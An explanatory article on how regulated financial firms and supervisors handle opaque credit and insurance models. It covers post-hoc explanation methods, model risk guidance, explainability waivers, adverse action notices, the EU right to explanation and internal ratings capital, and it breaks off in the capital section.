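# Compensating controls for opaque AI models in regulated finance: human review, monitoring and override authority

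## Opaque models and the controls around them

Banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms use models to decide whom to lend to, what to charge for insurance and which payments to investigate. Some of these models, including neural networks, language models and large collections of decision trees, are opaque, meaning that people cannot fully follow how they turn inputs into an output. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, generally expect a firm to be able to explain the models behind its important decisions. A firm that cannot fully explain a model may offer other safeguards, called compensating controls, such as closer monitoring, narrower use of the model, or review by employees who can change a decision. Some supervisors now accept these controls, on conditions, and the practical question is how much of a missing explanation they can replace.

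### One loan application

Suppose a person with an income of £30,000 asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. The bank collects the inputs: income, existing debts, missed payments and a few dozen other items from the form and a credit bureau. It feeds them into a gradient-boosted model, which is a sum of small decision trees. The training program builds the trees one after another and fits each to the errors that the earlier ones leave. Every tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is income below £32,000? any missed payments in the past year?) that ends in a number. The model adds the numbers and converts the total into a probability of default:

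$$F(x) = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is a starting value, $T$ is the number of trees and $f_t(x)$ is the number tree $t$ gives for applicant $x$. For this applicant the total is −1.52, so the probability of default is 18%. The bank's cut-off is 15%, so the provisional decision is a refusal. Because the score is close to the cut-off, the bank follows its policy and sends the case to a reviewer, an employee who examines the model's output and may change the decision. If a reviewer decides to depart from the output, that decision is called an override. This reviewer reads the file and lets the refusal stand, and the bank sends a letter.

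The bank has every input and output on record, and if it built the model itself, it can print out every tree. The model is hard to understand because it has so many splits and they interact. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested models of this type with 200 trees, each three or five splits deep. A tree five splits deep has up to 31 splits in total, so the whole model has up to 6,200, and a single applicant passes through as many as 1,000 of them. Each split is easy to read on its own, but the effect of an extra £1,000 of income depends on the outcomes of other splits in the same tree and differs from tree to tree. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International Settlements, cites work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at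 once.

The bank can also observe whether borrowers later repay. If it lends to 1,000 people with scores of about 10%, roughly 100 of them should default, and anyone can compare that with the actual number without understanding the model's trees. This evidence arrives late, and it is incomplete because the bank observes repayment only on the loans it makes. It will never learn whether the refused applicant would have repaid.

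Banks accept opaque models because they predict better. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that tree ensembles have outperformed both single models and neural networks in a decade of benchmarking on typical credit data. It describes their margin over logistic regression, the traditional scorecard method with one weight per input, as "material but not overwhelming". So a lender that uses boosted trees could usually have chosen a somewhat less accurate model that was easier to interpret.

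### Interpretability and explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's inner workings, and so *how* it arrived at an output. Explainability is how well a person can explain to someone else *why* the model produced that output. A single small decision tree is interpretable and therefore explainable. The 200-tree credit model is not interpretable, but the bank may still be able to explain reasonably well why this applicant's score was high. Both properties are matters of degree, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor to conclude something like "yes, to a certain extent" when asked whether a model is explainable.

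The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words the other way round. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority describes explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is close to how the FSI paper uses "interpretability". A bank that tells a supervisor its model is "explainable" should say whose definition it is using.

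### Post-hoc explanations

When a bank cannot interpret a model, it usually produces a post-hoc explanation by applying a separate technique to the model's output.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a score among the inputs, using a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Take just two inputs, and suppose that the average applicant's predicted risk is 8%. Knowing only this applicant's income moves the prediction to 10%. Knowing only the missed payments moves it to 13%, and knowing both moves it to 18%. Income therefore adds 2 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, and SHAP credits it with the average, 3.5. Missed payments add 5 or 8, for an average of 6.5. The two shares sum to 10, exactly the gap between this applicant and the average. For $d$ inputs the share of input $i$ is

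$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other inputs and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ take the applicant's values. The technique fills in the rest from a background sample of other applicants. An exact answer takes $2^{d-1}$ sets per input, so the general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate it by sampling.

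LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the opaque model and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, ideally the smallest such difference. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea with the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. This is useful to a layperson and reveals nothing about the model's internal structure. However, several counterfactual explanations can be true at once, since a smaller loan or one fewer missed payment might also have changed the decision. The smallest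 change may also be one that the applicant cannot make.

All of these techniques have known failures, the most basic being that an explanation may be unfaithful to the model. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the classic argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so the model would have been interpretable all along. Any explanation of an opaque model is therefore wrong somewhere. If a method agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are incorrect, and nobody knows which ones. LIME does worse in some tests. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), its simple model had a median R² of 0.545 (1 is a perfect fit) even close to the case it was explaining, and a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5.

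Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly can rely on entirely different inputs, because inputs tend to be correlated. If income and postcode are correlated, for example, the explanation may attribute a decision to income when the model used postcode, and a bank looking for unlawful discrimination would miss it.

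Explanations can also be unstable. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same refused applicant. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, and the next ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. On a larger set of 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. Both are bad cases from a neural network, and on the smaller German Credit data the top input stayed the same about 96% of the time. A version of SHAP made for tree models computes the values without sampling, so a bank with boosted trees can avoid much of this noise. The bank still has to choose which other applicants to compare with, and Hwang and colleagues point out that a different comparison group changes what SHAP measures. LIME has no such remedy, and *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found it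 less stable than SHAP throughout. On the German Credit data, LIME was less stable for all three boosted models than for a random forest, another kind of tree ensemble.

Retraining can also change how a model's inputs rank in importance. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, varying only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate. Credit limit was the most important input in 96 of them and second in the other four, but one input in the middle of the ranking moved between 15th and 61st place. This is fairly reassuring about a credit model's most important inputs, but less so about an individual refusal letter, where the third or fourth reason may well be an input whose rank is unstable.

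The underlying problem is that no one has a correct explanation to check the others against. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this matters little when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. It matters a great deal when a bank has refused someone a loan, because the bank chooses the explanation technique and its settings, and has a strong incentive to pick whichever defensible explanation is hardest to contest.

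### Model risk management

Banks had rules for untrustworthy models long before these techniques existed. Model risk management is a firm's set of rules for building, validating, using and monitoring its models. The main US text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output. The risk rises with a model's complexity and the importance of its use. The guidance is not enforceable in itself and does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

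Validation checks whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, normally before its first use. One part assesses conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. A validator can read the weights in a scorecard that has only a dozen and object to one with the wrong sign. Checking 6,200 splits this way is impractical, and the agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical in some cases. Another part is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened later, like the count of defaults above. Monitoring then continues for as long as the model is in use.

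The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to make the organisation act. Opacity mostly undermines their expertise, since an expert who cannot follow the model has to probe it from outside by varying the inputs and watching the score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that model risk rules demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because the rules require the most scrutiny of the riskiest models and a lack of explainability helps make a model risky.

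### What counts as a compensating control

The term "compensating control" comes from fields with stricter standards than AI governance. In auditing, it means a control that makes up for a flaw in a company's other financial controls. Under *AS 2201*, a standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, a compensating control mitigates the flaw only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material, so general vigilance does not qualify.

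The payment card industry has a fuller test for compensating controls. The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024) allows them when a legitimate, documented constraint stops a firm from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, give a similar level of defence, address any added risk, and go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires. In the council's own example, a firm must encrypt administrators' passwords in transit so that an eavesdropper cannot read them. A firm that fails to do so cannot use complex passwords and lockouts after failed login attempts as compensating controls, because neither stops eavesdropping and the standard already requires both.

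Much of what banks offer in place of an explanation looks weaker by this standard. Good model risk management already includes routine monitoring of every important model, so routine monitoring of an opaque model does not compensate for its opacity. In *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, the council reserves compensating controls for firms that cannot meet a requirement. It directs firms that would rather meet the requirement differently to a separate process, with its own documentation and tests. A bank that prefers boosted trees to logistic regression is plainly in the second group.

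Financial supervisors use the idea more loosely. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write of better risk management, data governance and human oversight "to compensate for insufficient explainability", but they don't require that the firm had no other choice. In that sense, a compensating control is a safeguard that serves the purpose of a requirement the model cannot meet, in this case full explainability.

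On the card industry's worksheet for compensating controls, a firm must state the objective of the original control. This requirement is also useful for opaque models. An explanation has at least four objectives, and any safeguard around an opaque model should be judged by which of them it serves.

The first purpose of explanations is finding errors. NIST observes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. If SHAP attributes most of an applicant's score to missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, the bank has found a fault in its data. An explanation method that is wrong one time in ten still provides useful leads, so Rudin's objection has less force here than for a letter to the customer.

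Customers also need reasons for decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should let a person understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. US lenders must give specific reasons when they turn someone down. Monthly accuracy figures, even excellent ones, don't explain an individual decision.

Supervisors also want explanations partly because they help hold firms to account. This may be the easiest purpose to serve by other means. A named reviewer with recorded authority over the decision can be held responsible for it without understanding how the model works, but this provides little accountability if the reviewer tends to follow the model's score even when the file contradicts it (automation bias).

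The last purpose is to foresee failure. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies hold that using a model effectively depends on clearly understanding its limitations. Suppose the credit model was trained on data from years of low interest rates and treats large variable-rate debts as harmless. Someone who could see that would expect trouble as soon as rates began to rise. Outcomes analysis would reveal the same fault only after enough borrowers had defaulted.

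## When supervisors accept a model that cannot be fully explained

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the fullest argument for letting a firm use an opaque model in return for other safeguards. Their FSI paper has no legal force and gives their own views, not those of the Bank for International Settlements. However, it spells out steps in the argument that supervisors often leave unstated, so readers can check each one.

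### The argument for a waiver

They argue that complex models can perform better than simple ones. If supervisors prohibit every model that falls short of the explainability standard, banks and insurers lose that improvement and may manage risks and serve customers less well. Other safeguards can contain the risk of using a model that cannot be fully explained, so supervisors could grant "explainability waivers" to a limited set of models.

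A waiver is the last step in a longer process. A firm first sets an explainability standard for each use, and sets it higher where it will have to justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where wrong outputs would be expensive. It then either picks an interpretable model or applies several post-hoc techniques to an opaque one, because a single technique rarely suits everyone who needs an explanation. Developers who still prefer the complex model have to justify it. They might do this by running it against simpler challenger models in scenarios where the inputs differ substantially. Only a model that still misses the standard needs a waiver, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attach three conditions:

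- The model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional models.
- Its explainability gap, meaning the distance between the explanation the firm can give and the one the standard requires, is limited.
- The decision takes account of how risky the model's use is.

The firm must also put safeguards in place. The paper suggests:

- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, including tests by third parties
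- continuous monitoring of whether outputs stay consistent as conditions vary
- stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions
- for uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, readiness to withdraw the model as soon as a relevant flaw appears
- disclosure of how the firm has adjusted the model to make its outputs more reliable.

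Supervisors could plausibly accept the boosted-tree credit model. Its use is risky, but the lender can compute SHAP values for it without sampling noise and can say roughly what drove most scores. Supervisors would be less likely to accept a language model that reads loan applications and recommends a decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the opacity of language models may confine them to low-risk activities, partly because firms don't know how the developers trained them.

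### How much better complex models are

In a 2023 report, Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), and the Global Risk Institute questioned whether complex models always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this only in a footnote. Their argument survives this objection because it requires only that complex models are sometimes better. But the objection does mean that a firm has to show the improvement on its own data rather than rely on the general reputation of boosted trees or neural networks.

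That is harder than it sounds. Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to a scorecard or a boosted model until each has approved 10,000 loans. Of the scorecard's loans, 400 default, and of the boosted model's, 360. A 10% cut in defaults is worth having. If each default costs £6,000, the lender saves £240,000. But the standard error of the difference between the two counts is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96 \;+\; 10{,}000 \times 0.036 \times 0.964} \approx 27$$

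so the gap of 40 is only about one and a half standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With ten times as many loans and the same default rates, the gap would be 400 and the standard error about 85, which all but rules out chance. A large lender could therefore satisfy the word "unambiguously" with an improvement that a small lender might need years to demonstrate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give no threshold for "significantly" either. The margin over logistic regression in the credit benchmarks, "material but not overwhelming", might or might not qualify.

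The choice of challenger also matters, because a firm that wants its opaque model approved has an incentive to compare it with an outdated scorecard. A fairer comparison would be with the best interpretable model the firm can build, such as a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite work by Alonso-Robisco and others that constrains a credit model's internal logic during training, with the aim of improving both its predictions and its interpretability. Where this succeeds, the firm can no longer justify a waiver by citing a trade-off between the two.

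The tests with different inputs deserve more weight than they usually get. A complex model does better largely because it picks up interactions in its training data, and some of those may disappear when interest rates or the mix of applicants change. A model that performs 10% better than a simpler one in ordinary years but 20% worse in a recession is not clearly the better model, even if ordinary years outnumber recessions.

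### What a ban would give up

The case for waivers is weaker if a firm can get much of the improvement without letting the opaque model make decisions. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published guidance on supervising insurers' use of AI. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, one option is to use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune more traditional models.

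For example, the lender's boosted model might give one group of applicants much higher scores than the scorecard does. Analysts investigate and find that missed payments predict default far more strongly among people with many credit lines. They add a term for that combination to the scorecard, and a validator can read its weight like any other. The lender then measures how much of the boosted model's advantage is left. Under a ban on opaque decision models, the lender would lose only this remaining advantage, so it should have to justify any waiver on that basis.

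This treatment will probably not work on all of the advantage. The Dutch central bank and markets authority note that AI can produce unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. A rule that requires every result to make sense to an expert would discard those estimates. A ban would therefore sacrifice some performance, but probably less than the raw difference between the two models.

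The gains and losses also fall on different people. The lender keeps most of the £240,000. Applicants benefit on average if a more accurate model turns away fewer people who would have repaid, but someone refused because of a fault in the model bears all the harm from that refusal and is less likely to discover the fault.

### Whether the safeguards contain the risk

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list safeguards but offer no evidence of how much risk each one removes, so this part of the argument has the least support.

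A boosted-tree model gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs, so it will pass every repeatability test, even if it wrongly treats large variable-rate debts as harmless. Repeatability testing is more useful for a language model, whose answer can vary even when the input does not. Stability testing, in which a tester changes an input slightly and looks for jumps in the score, is more informative for credit models. A jump from 9% to 18% for an extra £50 of debt would point to an error worth investigating. But a model whose scores change smoothly can still be wrong. Monitoring whether outputs remain consistent has the same weakness, because scores can hold steady while borrowers get into financial trouble.

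Circuit breakers and rapid withdrawal limit the damage after something has gone wrong. They work only if someone has chosen the right trigger and the firm has another way to make decisions when the model stops. The IAIS guidance advises insurers to make sure that an AI system can fail safely or pass the case to a person when they cannot have enough confidence in it under new conditions.

Much therefore depends on human oversight, which opacity also weakens. The Swiss supervisor FINMA has warned that people cannot understand, explain or reproduce some AI results and so cannot critically assess them. This applies to reviewers as well as supervisors. A reviewer can still catch mistakes by using information that the model lacks, such as a letter showing that a missed payment was the bank's own error, but this is a narrower role than "human oversight" suggests. Some officials seem to share this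 doubt. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

Requiring a limited explainability gap matters because a small gap leaves the safeguards little to make up for, so it is less important that nobody has measured their effect. But nobody has a good way to measure the gap either, since there is no correct explanation to compare with the firm's. A supervisor applying the requirement will need a rough substitute, such as giving a validator the explanations for 100 refused applicants, asking which way each score will move when a given input changes, and counting the correct answers. If the validator gets 95 right, the explanations are usable, but 60 is little better than guessing.

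Supervisors would also need staff who can judge such evidence. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this "no trivial task", because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand.

### Opacity and risk ratings

Model risk rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call ironic. Firms rate each model by the importance of its use, its complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs and assumptions, and its possible effect on customers. If a lender could use either a scorecard or a boosted model for the same loans, the boosted model would get the higher rating only because it is more complex.

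It makes sense to ask for more evidence about an opaque model, because opacity is a reason to doubt it. A lender can supply almost unlimited further testing of a boosted model, but not much more explanation. A waiver of the explanation requirement would let the lender meet the heavier demand for evidence with tests. However, the waiver is also supposed to depend on how risky the use is, so it will be hardest to get for the models with the highest risk ratings, which need it most. An opaque model that sorts internal mail hardly needs a waiver, because nobody expects a detailed explanation of it.

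One solution is to base ratings mainly on what could go wrong. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies partly does this by separating a model's inherent risk, which includes its complexity, from its materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what it is for. Material models warrant more rigorous oversight, while a bank may do little more than list and monitor an immaterial one, however complex.

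The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, went further in November 2026 in a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. Under the framework, a risk rating may rest on the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The OCC was thinking mainly of generative AI and AI agents, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. But if a lender applied the same idea to its credit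 models, the scorecard and the boosted model would get the same rating.

This solution could let a firm count human oversight twice, because oversight lowers the model's rating. The firm could add a reviewer, move the model to a lower tier with a weaker explainability standard, and then cite the same reviewer as a compensating control for whatever explanation is still missing. To prevent this, a supervisor has to rate the model as if it had no reviewer.

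### How the authorities differ

The IAIS comes closest to explicitly accepting other governance measures in place of a full explanation. It says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where the effect on consumers or solvency is material. Where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, insurers could consider simpler models instead. If an insurer cannot explain a highly complex system well enough, it should consider adding and documenting "complementary governance measures", such as human oversight and guardrails like better data management. An insurer with a high-risk and highly complex model could therefore use this guidance to support either switching to a simpler model or adding such measures. Judging by the FSI paper's summary, the IAIS doesn't make these measures conditional on superior performance,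 so in that respect it is more permissive than Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, took a similar position in its August 2025 opinion on AI governance, which also names human oversight as a complementary measure when a model cannot be sufficiently explained.

The US banking agencies have made a formal waiver largely unnecessary. In April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, the main US guidance on model risk for fifteen years, with SR 26-2, which they consider most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who objects to an unexplained credit model therefore has to connect the problem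 to a breach of the law or a danger to the bank, and cannot rely on the guidance alone.

SR 26-2 also accepts benchmarking, or comparison with another model, where a model's theory is impractical to evaluate. If the boosted model puts an applicant's risk at 18% and the scorecard puts it at 11%, the validator has a case to examine. Benchmarking is good at finding gross errors, such as a variable coded backwards. It is less good at showing whether an opaque model is worth using. The boosted model can beat the scorecard only on applicants where the two disagree, and the bank has to wait for repayments to learn which model was right.

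The agencies describe one arrangement that closely resembles a compensating control. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, in which case sound practice is to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This arrangement is temporary because validation is eventually completed, but an opaque model may never be explained, so the same controls would have to work indefinitely.

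The UK has kept closer to the traditional approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority lists lack of explainability among the factors that make a model complex in SS1/23, its 2023 statement on model risk management for banks. A bank can still use an opaque model, but the opacity raises the model's complexity rating and therefore the scrutiny it receives. The authority also expects the bank to understand a model's merits and limitations and to communicate them to its users.

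Canada started from a stricter position. In its 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, OSFI expected validation to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute said in a joint report that year that the right level of explainability depends on what needs explaining, to whom, how material the use is and how complex the model is. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

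Singapore's rules are the newest and give firms the longest time to comply. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability start a year later. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that respondents to the consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk.

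Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes explainability and human oversight as life cycle controls in MAS's November 2025 draft guidelines. If the final guidelines keep that arrangement, firms have until October 2028 to meet the expectations for both. Under the draft, firms would decide how much explainability each use needs according to its risk, and give the people who oversee AI the necessary skills and authority. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* reports that oversight should also account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and include documented interventions. The guidelines are not binding, but Hogan Lovells expects MAS to look at AI governance in its routine inspections.

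### Models from outside suppliers

The authorities disagree most about models that a firm buys. Such a model may be opaque because the supplier keeps its workings secret, regardless of how complex it is. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

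The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule. Under its 2022 standards, firms must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if they do not fully understand it, even if they add monitoring or human review. If the UK applied such a rule literally, many of those firms could have to stop using some of their AI.

Japan's Financial Services Agency is far more lenient, and concedes that validation may have to rely on the best available information. The US agencies fall between the two. They recognise in SR 26-2 that a bank may never receive a supplier's code, data or methodology, but sound practice still includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and checking its results against outcomes. MAS stresses responsibility. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms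 will answer for the AI used in their services, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A firm in Singapore can therefore buy a model it only partly understands, but it remains responsible when the model fails.

The Emirati rule has the practical advantage of giving banks a strong bargaining position, because a supplier that wants their business has to open its documentation. In the EU, the code of practice for AI developers serves a similar purpose less forcefully, through a standard form for documenting models. Disclosure removes secrecy, but it doesn't make a complex model easier to understand. A bank that persuades its supplier to hand over all 200 trees of a credit model will find the 6,200 splits as hard to follow as a bank that built the model itself would.

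## Where controls cannot replace an explanation

A supervisor can waive only the explanations that a firm owes to the supervisor. A loan applicant's right to reasons belongs to the applicant, so the supervisor cannot accept better monitoring in its place. Supervisors are also stricter about models that calculate a bank's own minimum capital, because the bank is required to hold less capital when such a model underestimates risk.

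### Adverse action notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that turns down an applicant must give them an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Failing to reach the lender's minimum score does not count as one. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and need not list more than about four reasons. But these must be the actual reasons, even if the applicant would see no connection with repaying a loan.

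A lender can therefore comply without understanding how its model works, provided it can identify accurately what counted most against one person.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, once explained what this meant for credit decisions that rely on complex, opaque models. Lenders had to give specific reasons for these decisions too. According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this applied even if the lender itself could not accurately identify the reasons. In effect, a lender that could not get accurate reasons out of a model could not lawfully use it to refuse credit.

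Under a second circular, from 2023, a lender could not simply choose the closest reason from the checklist on Regulation B's sample form if its model had relied on something else. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires notices from anyone, including insurers, who takes adverse action because of information in a consumer report (Federal Register, 2024).

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a newsletter from the law firm WBK, reports that the agency might reissue some of these documents. The withdrawal removed an official statement that a model's complexity is no defence, but the circulars only interpreted the law. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, make no exception for complex models, and allow applicants to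 sue.

### How SHAP values become stated reasons

For example, a boosted model might estimate a US applicant's default risk at 18%, compared with an average of 8%. The lender refuses anyone at 15% or above. The middle column shows how SHAP divides the 10-point gap among the inputs. The last column shows what the model would predict if only that input were changed to the average applicant's value.

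| Input | SHAP share (points) | Risk if only this input were average |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2.8 | 15.2% |
| High card balances | 2.5 | 13.0% |
| Short credit history | 2.5 | 13.0% |
| Short time in current job | 2.2 | 15.8% |

To write the notice, the lender discards inputs that lowered the applicant's risk and adds together those that measure much the same thing, such as three counts of late payments. It ranks the remaining inputs, with missed payments first in this case, and matches each to a plain phrase, such as "late payments on credit accounts".

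A counterfactual explanation gives a different answer. The applicant's risk would still be 15.2% with an average payment record, and the lender would refuse, but with average card balances the risk would be 13% and the lender would approve. The two methods disagree because high card balances raise this model's risk estimate only for people with short credit histories. The combination adds 5 points, which SHAP splits equally between the two inputs, but changing either one removes all 5.

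Both methods describe the model correctly, but the counterfactual is more useful to the applicant. Without it, the applicant could clear up the missed payments, reapply with the same card balances and be refused again.

SHAP can also give different reasons for the same decision, depending on which group the applicant is compared with. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender use either all applicants or those who only just passed, and allows other methods that give similar results. If the people who only just passed had missed about as many payments as this applicant, missed payments would rank lower among the reasons or drop off the list. With only four inputs, the lender can put them all on the notice, so the order matters little. A real model has dozens, so the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant sees. A careful lender would run more than one method and be wary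 of any reason that only one of them produces.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

EU law requires something closer to an explanation of how the decision was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company provided nothing further. The case reached the Court of Justice when she tried to enforce that ruling.

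The Viennese court's expert thought the claimant should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, the ranges within which different data got the same value, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers. But the Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and a firm must explain the processing even when it is complex.

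The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for compliance to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This helps lenders that use opaque models, because they can test a counterfactual by running the model again, whereas no test can show which ranking of reasons is correct. A lender that operates in both the US and the EU could comply with both sets of rules and still give two identical applicants different explanations. It could cite "missed payments" to the applicant in Ohio and tell the one in Vienna that "lower card balances would have led to approval."

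Suppliers also can't withhold an explanation simply by claiming trade secrecy. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. A bank that buys a credit score should therefore make sure its contract entitles it to enough information to explain a refusal.

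This right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, as defined in Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers partly automated decisions. It applies when a firm bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the firm cannot avoid this duty by adding a human reviewer. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in lending it mainly covers refusals in which a person took part.

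Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed the rules for classifying such systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Article 86 appears to apply already because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

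### What an internal ratings model does

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that losses fall on its owners before its depositors. Under the standardised approach, the rules set a risk weight for each type of loan. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank uses its own estimates, with its supervisor's permission. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) reports that the large banks it supervises used internal models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure in June 2024.

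For ordinary consumer loans, the bank estimates the probability of default (PD) and the share of the loan it would lose after a default (LGD). A formula in the Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital, converts these into capital per euro lent:

$$K = \mathrm{LGD}\left[N\!\left(\frac{G(\mathrm{PD}) + \sqrt{R}\,G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right) - \mathrm{PD}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the standard normal distribution function, $G$ is its inverse, and $R$ is a correlation between 3% and 16% that the rules set lower for riskier borrowers. The formula estimates losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, then subtracts the losses the bank expects on average.

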